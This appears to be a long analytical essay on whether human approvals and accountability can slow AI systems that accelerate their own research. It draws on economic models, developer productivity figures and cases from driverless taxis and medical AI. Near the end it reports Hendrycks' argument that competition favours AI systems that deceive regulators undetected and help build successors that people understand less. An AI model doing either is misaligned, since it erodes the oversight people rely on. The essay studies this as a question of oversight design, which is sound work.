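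The economists ask when this loop would produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no more people or computing capacity. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. In their basic model the condition is

a + b × c > 1

Here *a* is how strongly the rate of new improvements responds to the algorithms already found, *b* is how strongly it responds to the capability of the models, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If the total is below 1, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips. In traditional industries *a* alone is well below 1, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Machines that can do research would therefore lead to Good's intelligence explosion only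 if their help outweighs this growing difficulty.

People can weaken the loop through b. If AI systems can do only part of the research, better systems don't speed up the rest, so the people doing it limit the overall pace. At the start of the 100-day cycle example, making the AI's share of the work 1% faster makes the cycle 0.8% faster. Once that work is ten times as fast, another 1% speeds up the cycle by only 0.29%, and at a hundred times by 0.04%. A fixed wait in every cycle would therefore eventually end the self-sustaining acceleration, if each wait covered the same amount of progress. This is the strongest form of the argument from accountability, and it fails if companies let each decision cover more progress. A shortage of computing power or data could weaken the loop in the same way, with no human involved.

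### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their model, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In the model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. The third is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

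They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. A gain of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold increase.

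They call this calculation very rough, and the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Research also depends on computing, so a fourfold gain in what people produce raises total research output by less than fourfold. Both points suggest that the true figure was below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over the period they studied, but it may have been stronger by the end.

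Even a modest amount of waiting for approval could account for the whole gap between 9% and 15%. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's staff used to spend 16 days in every 100 waiting for approvals, and that the same work still involves the same wait. If they are now four times as productive, what used to take 100 days takes 25, and 16 of those are waiting. The work itself has gone from 84 days to 9, so it is more than nine times as fast. Without the waits, the gain would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. If they had spent only 1 day in 100 waiting, removing the waits would hardly change the result. Nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth, and the staff's estimates don't show it because they cover only the overall gain.

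The same paper distinguishes between whether AI research can be automated and whether it will be, which helps the argument from accountability. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" when AI systems could, by themselves and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. But "automatability does not imply automation", because slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in the work. Liability and budget responsibility might do the same. The paper does not estimate how many people would stay, and it leaves for future work the question of how a developer chooses which research tasks to automate.

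### Delay alone does not stop the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats delay directly, and his results are less favourable to the argument from accountability. Burtsev, a mathematician, asks whether a small gain in AI research ability grows or fades over successive rounds of development. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for an infection:

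R = χ × a / σ

The letter a now stands for how much a more capable system could raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The term χ, which Burtsev calls "operational closure", is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the successor. The term σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability advances. If R is above 1, a small gain produces a larger one in the next round, and if R is below 1, the gains shrink each round.

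This formula does not include τ, the time an improvement takes to come back as faster research. A longer delay therefore slows a self-amplifying loop but cannot stop it from amplifying itself. How much it slows the loop depends on how fast research is going. When research is very fast compared with the delay, the growth rate approaches a limit of ln R/τ, so a gain multiplies by R once every delay period. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a gain multiplies by 2.25 in a year. If human decisions add two months to the delay, it multiplies by 1.84. But when progress is so slow that research gets harder by only 10% a year, the same two months reduce growth from about 4.7% a year to 4.6%.

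This is consistent with the earlier result that a fixed wait in every cycle eventually ends the acceleration, because in the 100-day cycle everything stops during the wait. In Burtsev's model, research continues during the delay with the help of older AI systems, and only the benefit of the newest improvement arrives late. Anthropic's 14-day wait on new frontier models works like the delay in Burtsev's model, since research can continue with the older models.

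Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year in his main scenarios. A 14-day waiting period would lengthen that by about 8%. If AI shortened the delay to 30 days, the same 14 days would lengthen it by nearly half, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would make it three or four times as long. A fixed waiting period would therefore have a large effect only if development became very fast, which is when its supporters most want it to work.

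Human review can push R below 1 by lowering χ. Burtsev lists review among the bottlenecks that can tighten as AI systems produce more. Suppose R is 1.2 when 60% of the potential gain reaches the next system. If reviewers fall so far behind that only 45% gets through, R drops to 0.9 and the gains start to shrink. An improvement that is never reviewed is lost, but one that waits a month and then goes into the next model is only delayed. Burtsev notes that χ can stay high with a good deal of human participation if people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

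None of this shows what R is today. Burtsev has no direct measurements of a, χ or σ, and he presents his scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. He also shows that several developers can each have an R below 1 and still form a self-amplifying industry, if improvements at one company speed up research at the others. One company's strict reviews might then slow the improvement of its own models without stopping self-amplification across the industry.

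### What the developers have measured

Code review is the best-documented human bottleneck in AI development. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened and that the company calls it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Neither account gives the length of the queue, so the number of days that review adds to a project is unknown.

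Anthropic's other figures fit the same pattern. Its engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and its research staff think they produce four times as much. But the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven, which is only about 1.75 times as fast. The gains shrink from lines of code to staff output to model capability, as one would expect if some steps have not sped up. However, the three figures use different starting points, the last covers AI models in general rather than Anthropic's alone, and lines of code exaggerate the gain. A shortage of computing power would also produce this pattern, even if every approval were instant.

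Machines can take over some code review from people. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. Claude also needs less human help with coding than it used to. For a year, Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another Claude judged what counted as success.

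OpenAI found that humans intervened in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In a sense, this is evidence that humans still hold back the agents, but the company describes the interventions as steering that the agents need in order to succeed, particularly on harder tasks. An agent that has misunderstood a problem needs correcting whether or not anyone is accountable for the result. The figure also does not show how long the agents waited, because a correction typed in ten seconds counts the same as an answer that came the next day.

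Researchers at OpenAI can now often continue their work without waiting for a colleague's expertise, and nobody has lost the power to decide as a result. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026 because coding agents are good at this troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown.

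### Skill or permission?

Only time spent waiting for an accountable decision, not time spent waiting for skill, supports the argument from accountability. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would still make the work wait for a person if an AI system could do her part equally well at the same cost. If not, the work was waiting for her skill. If so, the company wanted someone to answer for the decision, and her part would be automatable but not automated, in the terms that Cunningham and colleagues use.

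A delay caused by missing skill should shrink as AI systems improve. Anthropic thinks that even "research taste", the ability to tell which problems and results matter, might be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. A delay caused by accountability would remain, and by Amdahl's law it would take up a growing share of the cycle. Today's figures probably overstate how much accountability slows research now, because so much of the human time they record is spent supplying skill that AI systems lack. They are also a poor guide to how much accountability would slow research by AI systems that no longer needed that help.

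The same person often supplies both the skill to check work and the accountability for it. An engineer who reviews an agent's code looks for bugs and, by accepting the change, becomes answerable for it. If an automated reviewer became better than she is at finding bugs, the company would have to decide whether her acceptance was still worth waiting for.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could use to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Several would help distinguish what AI can do from what it is allowed to do. The most direct is a list of the actions AI systems may take, such as starting a training run or changing code that is in use, and how much human approval each one needs. The list would show where a company requires permission, but the paper warns that it might not show what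 happens in practice, because managers can grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought.

A company could test whether the people giving permission also contribute skill by comparing AI systems working alone with teams of people and AI on the same research tasks. If the systems do just as well alone, those tasks didn't need human help. The result depends on what the people are allowed to do, so Chan and colleagues want the rules for working together fixed in advance. They also suggest counting the defects in AI-written code and analyses according to how closely people reviewed them. If reviewed work is no better than unreviewed work, the reviewers would seem to add little except delay and someone to hold responsible. The company would have to account for the fact that people probably review the riskiest work most closely, which could make careful review look useless when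 it isn't.

Chan and colleagues propose a short survey of the people involved in the largest decisions, such as whether to start a training run or how to divide computing capacity between teams. Among other things, the survey would ask whether they had adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes. A company could attach the survey to the sign-off it already requires for a training run. If managers nearly always adopt the recommendation unchanged, they may mainly be giving permission, although they might also have studied it carefully and agreed for good reasons. Chan and colleagues consider this information highly sensitive and suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments.

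Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would add a measure of the hours they spend reviewing AI output, as opposed to directing it or designing experiments. But review hours don't show how long a company's agents were held up, because work that takes an hour to review may have waited five minutes or five days beforehand. None of the 14 measurements records how long finished work waits for a decision.

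A company's approval software could easily log when an agent asked for a decision, when someone opened the request, when they answered, and whether the agent had other work in the meantime. Combined with the list of permissions and the comparison of teams, those records would show whether accountable decisions take up about 16 days in 100 or only one.

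## When does it pay a firm to keep a human approval?

A firm benefits financially from keeping a human approval when the approval saves it more than the review and the delay cost. The firm counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it expects to pay for it, so it can profit from dropping an approval that is well worth its cost to everyone else. This gap between the firm's interest and everyone else's is widest when the harm is large enough to bankrupt the firm. In other industries, companies have removed people from risky decisions mainly by accepting liability themselves, after a period in which people checked the machine's work.

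### The calculation

Judge Learned Hand's test weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. A court using this test counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A firm working out what is profitable counts only its internalised share, the fraction of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for itself. That share falls below 1 when victims do not know who harmed them, cannot prove their case, or do not think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. The firm must also allow for a reviewer who misses the problem. It keeps the approval if

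internalised share × chance of harm × chance the reviewer catches it × damage > cost of review + cost of delay

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes a change to software that other companies rely on, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the change will do $50 million of damage. A reviewer would catch 40% of such changes, and the firm expects to pay for 30% of any damage. The approval is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.4 × $50 million = $6,000 to the firm. It costs $10,000, made up of $2,000 for the engineer's time and $8,000 for the delay, so the firm drops it. But the approval would have prevented $20,000 of expected harm to all parties, twice its cost, so dropping it is negligent under Hand's test.

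The approval would pay for itself if the firm answered requests faster, so that the wait cost $3,000 instead of $8,000 and the total cost fell to $5,000. It would also pay for itself if the firm expected to bear more than half of the damage, because it would then save the firm more than its original cost of $10,000. A legislature can therefore preserve an approval by raising liability, though a manager may achieve as much by having requests answered faster.

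More liability does not make an approval worth its cost if the reviewer catches too little. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than 14% of plainly dangerous commands. At 14%, the approval in the example prevents $7,000 of expected harm and costs $10,000, so even a firm that paid for all the damage would be right to drop it. If an automatic filter already stops nine in ten of the bad changes, the reviewer can catch only some of the remaining tenth, and the approval prevents only $2,000 of expected harm. As automatic checks improve, fewer human approvals will be worth their cost, even by Hand's test.

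The case for approvals is much stronger when the firm's own money is at risk, because the firm bears the whole loss. Suppose a 50-day training run costs $50 million, a flaw in the plan has a 2% chance of wasting all of it, and a reviewer would catch 40% of such flaws. Her approval is worth $400,000. If the chips stood idle during the review, each day's wait would cost $1 million, more than the review is worth. But if they can do other work nine-tenths as valuable, a day's wait costs only $100,000. Budget responsibility therefore gives a developer a stronger reason than liability to keep approvals, at least for large runs.

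Nobody has reliable figures for frontier AI, and whether an approval pays depends heavily on them. A manager who puts the chance of harm in the first example at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 will value the approval at $60. Managers under pressure to move quickly have a reason to believe the lower probability.

### Harm that is larger than the firm

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this limit affects people and firms that might cause accidents. A defendant who cannot pay what a court orders is called "judgment-proof." In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident exactly like one that does $30,000 of harm, because he loses everything in either case.

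In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take. Let x be the cost of that care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and D the damage if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × D

A firm with assets A, smaller than D, can lose only A. If it is strictly liable and indifferent to risk, it minimises

x + p(x) × A

The firm therefore takes less care than it should, and none if its assets, A, are small enough. It takes more care as A grows.

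Liability gives a developer too little reason to keep an approval when an accident could do more damage than the developer can pay for. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion, and an approval would catch 40% of accidents that have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the approval is worth $40,000 to both the developer and society. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, the approval is worth $4 million to society but still only $40,000 to the developer, which would pay for just 1% of the damage. If the review and the wait together cost $100,000, the developer drops the approval in both cases. That is the right decision for society in the first case but a very bad one in the second.

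Frontier developers are rich enough that this limit matters only for very large accidents. But a developer worth $500 billion could not pay $500 billion in damages, because most of that value is expected future profit, which an accident on that scale would probably destroy. A company can lower the limit further by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns little, unless a court would make the parent pay.

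Requiring a person's approval does not solve this problem, because the person approves on the firm's behalf. Shavell (2005) finds that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and also engage in harmful activities too often. A research director who asks whether an experiment is good for the firm may conscientiously approve one that she would refuse if the firm had to pay for the worst outcome. She might catch every technical mistake and still leave out the losses that the firm would not have to pay.

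### Why negligence may protect approvals better

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm gains more from being careful under negligence because care removes its liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely.

In the first example, suppose the firm's internalised share is 30% because it owns $15 million and the accident would do $50 million of damage. Without the approval, its expected payment is 0.001 × $15 million = $15,000. Under strict liability, a reviewer who catches 40% of bad changes reduces this to $9,000. The $6,000 saving is less than the approval's $10,000 cost, so the firm drops the approval as before. Under negligence, if a court would accept the approval as reasonable care, the approval reduces the expected payment to zero. The firm then keeps it, because the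 $15,000 saving exceeds the cost.

This result assumes, as Shavell's model does, that a careless firm pays for every accident that follows. Real claimants must usually also prove that the carelessness caused the accident. A reviewer who catches 40% of bad changes would probably have missed any given one, so a firm that skipped the review could argue in every case that it would probably not have prevented the accident. If courts accepted this argument, keeping the approval would save the firm nothing. Evidence about the particular accident could defeat the argument, such as an agent's plan that openly described the dangerous step. Still, it is harder to hold a firm liable for skipping human review when reviewers are less reliable.

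### How much checking a firm will pay for

The calculation so far concerns one approval at a time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the choice for all the work that a firm, or a whole economy, might give to AI agents. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Every task in their model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first falls as computing capacity and knowledge grow. The second depends on people:

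cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes come to light / expert's experience

The time it takes to discover a mistake varies enormously. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn that she was wrong. The economists count that whole period as a cost, even if the checking itself takes an hour, because the person who approved the work remains answerable for any mistake not yet found. AI research includes both kinds of task. Tests can show within minutes whether a code change works, but a training method might make a model slightly less honest without anyone noticing for months.

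A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker. It has a person check the result only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking the task. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the economists call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". In the model, a firm can still give such tasks to agents and leave the results unchecked.

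The firm sets its budget by weighing the cost of checking against the liability it expects from unchecked work. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

cost of checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L

L is the amount of work the agents do, v is the share of that work that people verify, and τ measures how well the agents do what people intend. The firm pays ℓ for each unit of bad work that escapes checking. It keeps adding checks until one more would cost as much as the liability it avoids.

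Suppose that 2% of a firm's agent jobs go wrong and that each bad job costs the firm $500 in liability. An unchecked job then carries an expected liability of $10, so the firm checks every job that costs less than $10 to check. If a new law raises the cost of a bad job to $5,000, the firm will spend up to $100 on each check. If nobody can make the firm pay, liability gives it no reason to check. Better agents also reduce checking. If only 0.2% of jobs go wrong and each bad job still costs $500, the firm will spend no more than $1 on a check. Running more agents increases the total amount of checking, because the firm would be liable for more work if it went unchecked.

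A firm can profit from deploying unchecked work even when the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Suppose that each job an AI agent does earns the firm $30, that checking it costs $40, and that 2% of jobs are bad. A bad job does $5,000 of harm, of which the firm pays $500. If the firm checks a job, it loses $10. If it doesn't, it makes $20 on average after liability, while the expected total harm is $100. If the firm had to pay for all of the harm, it would lose money either way. It would then stop giving these jobs to agents, rather than add a human approval, until checking became cheaper or the agents became more reliable.

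Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checking also benefits its rivals, because it produces tools, legal precedents and knowledge about how agents fail. The firm pays the full cost of checking but receives only part of the benefit, so Catalini and colleagues expect too little checking wherever firms bear less than the full cost of harm. They also see a business opportunity in liability. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit".

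The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it against the behaviour of actual firms. The core model takes wages and verification budgets as given. The economists only sketch how a firm would choose its budget and leave the full treatment to a later version. Several of their bleaker conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that time and experience will continue to limit human checking while automation keeps getting cheaper, and that automating junior work leaves fewer people with enough experience to check anything. They also assume that unchecked work adds nothing to useful output, although much of it is presumably fine.

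Two of the economists' assumptions fit poorly with the evidence on reviewers. In their model, work counts as sound once people have verified it, but real reviewers miss a great deal. If reviewers catch only 40% of bad jobs, a check that would be worth $10 if they caught them all is worth $4. The economists also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, since both systems may have the same blind spots. But Anthropic's automated classifier caught dangerous commands far more often than its human testers did, so confidence in machine checking can be justified. However, those commands were plainly dangerous, and shared blind spots are more likely to matter when a problem is subtle.

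The prediction that firms will check more as their liability rises is much safer. It assumes only that a firm cares about money and that checks prevent some of the harm it would have to pay for. It does not imply that a person will do the checking.

### Driverless taxis

Several industries have already removed people from decisions that could hurt someone. In the three cases below, a public authority had some power to stop the company from doing this. AI developers don't need outside permission to drop approvals from their internal research. The cases are therefore evidence about what persuades outsiders to accept the removal of a human, and only indirectly about what a developer would do when it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

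Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. That month it published a study of 6.1 million miles of automated driving, nearly all with a trained driver behind the wheel. Waymo's researchers simulated what the car would have done each time if the driver had not taken over. They counted 18 real collisions or minor contacts and another 29 that happened only in simulation, which the drivers had probably prevented. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

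This is an unusually direct measurement of what a human check is worth. If a safety driver costs $25 an hour and the car averages 25 miles an hour, the drivers cost $1 a mile, or about $210,000 for each contact they prevented. That is too much to pay to prevent a minor collision. But 6.1 million miles could not reveal much about deadly crashes, because American roads see about one death for every 80 million miles driven. Waymo also ran the simulations itself. Better evidence came only after the drivers were removed, when a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

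When a Waymo car has no driver to blame, Waymo is the obvious company to sue. California also requires companies that test or deploy automated cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which modestly reduces the judgment-proof problem. However, damages may not be the largest cost of an accident. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. But California also suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. A firm that fears losing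 its licence has more reason to take care than expected damages alone would give it.

Waymo still has staff who help its cars remotely. In an unclear situation, a car can request their advice while its software continues to drive. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dark traffic lights at once and requested confirmation before crossing. A backlog of requests built up, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said that it had introduced these confirmations out of caution in the early days of the service and would now adjust them to its larger scale. The approval calculation predicts much the same change, because the checks had become more disruptive.

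British law transfers responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driver's seat to a company. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the regulator for how it drives. That company must be of good repute and good financial standing, so a firm with no reputation or assets to lose should not qualify. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for dangerous driving while the car is driving itself. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

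The Act requires evidence of safety before authorisation. Ministers must set safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The responsible company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information. The user-in-charge must take over when the car signals, with enough warning to do so, but does not have to watch the road until then. The Act therefore avoids the role Uber gave its safety driver. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

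### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so people with the disease need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without needing a doctor to interpret them, whether the patient should see a specialist. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. The following year, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of such autonomous systems must accept this liability.

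The developer had a commercial reason to accept liability. The system is used in ordinary clinics, whose staff usually cannot judge a retinal photograph. A family doctor would be foolish to answer for a diagnosis she could not check, and hiring a specialist to check every image would defeat the purpose of the product. Accepting liability let the developer sell a diagnosis that needs no human sign-off. This is a counterexample to the argument from accountability, according to which liability should keep a person in the decision.

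The FDA had strong evidence beforehand. Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, comparing its answers with those of an independent centre that used more detailed images. The system detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and it had to exceed 85% and 82.5%, targets fixed before the trial. It therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease, which the regulator accepted for a test that patients are supposed to repeat every year.

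Human review would also have caused harm by delaying care. In a later trial among 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. The approval calculation treats delay as a cost to the firm, but here delay mainly harmed patients, which was a good reason to remove the approval.

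People still take the photographs, and the clinic's doctor is still responsible for acting on the result. A specialist examines every patient the system refers. Nobody reviews the images it clears, so patients it wrongly clears depend on next year's test to catch the error.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions, but the trial is much less advanced than early publicity implied. The system, made by Doctronic, checks a patient's existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and decides whether to recommend a renewal. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. The law does not ordinarily let an AI program renew prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

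Doctronic offered to take on the liability and bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI. The policy is meant to hold the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk" whether or not the AI causes a patient's problem. The state's waiver does not protect the company from every claim. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance Models* describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

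The plan was to withdraw doctors gradually. According to Healthesystems, a doctor would review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and doctors would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune instead reported that doctors would review 250 renewals for each category of drug, followed by random checks of 10%. The difference matters because 250 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If the system made a serious mistake in 1.2% of renewals, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious mistake.

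In the first months of its trial, Doctronic's system matched doctors' decisions less often than the 99.2% the company had advertised. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). It flagged the other cases as needing more information, which the doctors thought was too cautious 31% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the system and the doctors agreed in about 85% of cases. The doctors may have been wrong in some of the remaining cases, but their approval was more than a formality, because it stopped 9% of the recommended renewals.

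Whether the doctors' review is worth its cost depends on how much harm the renewals they stop would have done. If a doctor earning $150 an hour takes two minutes over each recommendation, the review costs $5, which is more than the $4 patients were paying for the whole service, according to Medical Economics (2026). Since doctors stop about one recommendation in 11, their review pays for itself if the average renewal they stop would have done more than about $56 of harm. The state's page on the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, classes the disagreements reported in the first months as anything from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". On this evidence, the review could cost more or less than the harm it prevents. Delay also harms patients, because late renewals are a major reason they miss doses.

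In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, counting disagreements between reviewers and the system understates what a doctor contributes, because a reviewer who sees only the information the system collected may also miss what an examination would reveal. The board learned of the agreement only after the service was running, and it recommended immediate suspension.

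The state refused. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) also noted in its reply that a physician was reviewing every refill. Physician review is a fair defence of the trial's first phase, but it doesn't support moving to the next one, because later phases would remove the physicians' approvals. In October, nine months after the announcement, Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

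A newer Utah trial goes further, with less dangerous drugs. Since October 5, an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing eight acne creams and gels to patients who scan their faces with a phone. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. From then on, a doctor has to check just 10% or more of prescriptions, once a month. After the earlier complaints, Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

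Nolla's chief executive says that every prescription will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription. That resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since patients may blame a doctor who never saw their prescription. The monthly check can show that the system is making too many mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent those mistakes. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A monthly check would be a poor way to supervise an AI agent that could break into another company's computers overnight.

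## Does competition push AI developers to remove human decisions?

Competition pushes AI developers to remove human decisions, but mainly the small, frequent ones that hold up agents' work. In 2026 it did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from stopping or postponing some of their largest training runs. Both companies cited safety, but fear of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity could have led them to do much the same, and the public record doesn't show which motive mattered most.

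### From tools to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, makes the economic case for removing people. Branwen was responding to a proposal to keep AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. A "tool AI" works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it, while an "agent AI" takes the action itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered Google Maps as an example of a tool, because it ranks the possible routes and leaves the driver free to ignore them. If all advanced AI worked this way, every action would require a human decision.

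Gwern's economic objection rests on Amdahl's law. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can at most double the program's speed, while a competitor without an overseer does not have this limit. The gain from removing the person also grows as the software improves, so a firm may eventually prefer a program without an overseer because it is faster and cheaper, even if it is worse in other ways. Gwern finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

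People can also make the work worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, even misclicks, were increasingly deciding the games by about 2007.

He also argues that acting makes an AI system more capable. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that receives a fixed set of data. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This matters more for AI research than for stock trading, because choosing experiments is a large part of the research. A laboratory that approves each experiment separately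 loses some of the benefit of using an automated researcher.

The argument about capability has a mixed record. The language models of the early 2020s gained most of their ability by predicting stored text, without taking actions. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the shift to agents more simply, saying it "makes business sense" because users want them.

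Gwern compares a system that needs approval for every action with one that needs none, but most of a developer's options lie between the two. If agents can run a thousand small experiments within a standing limit and stop for approval only before a large training run, the developer keeps nearly all of the speed. Gwern also concedes that legal rules and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His argument is good evidence that competition pushes developers to remove human decisions, but not of how far they will go.

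### Survival of the least supervised

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition can remove human control even if nobody wants it to. Natural selection needs only variation, copying, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep whatever succeeds. Companies then have to rely more on AI to stay competitive, and those that use it best come to dominate the market.

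Hendrycks expects this process to favour bad behaviour that goes unpunished. He gives the example of a business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught, which gives it an edge over one that refuses on principle. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he later wrote with two colleagues, applies the idea to AI research. It counts AI systems helping people build more intelligent but harder to understand successors as "selfish" behaviour, because this reduces human control, even if the systems don't intend it to. The more intelligent designs spread because they work, and people understand AI systems less as a result.

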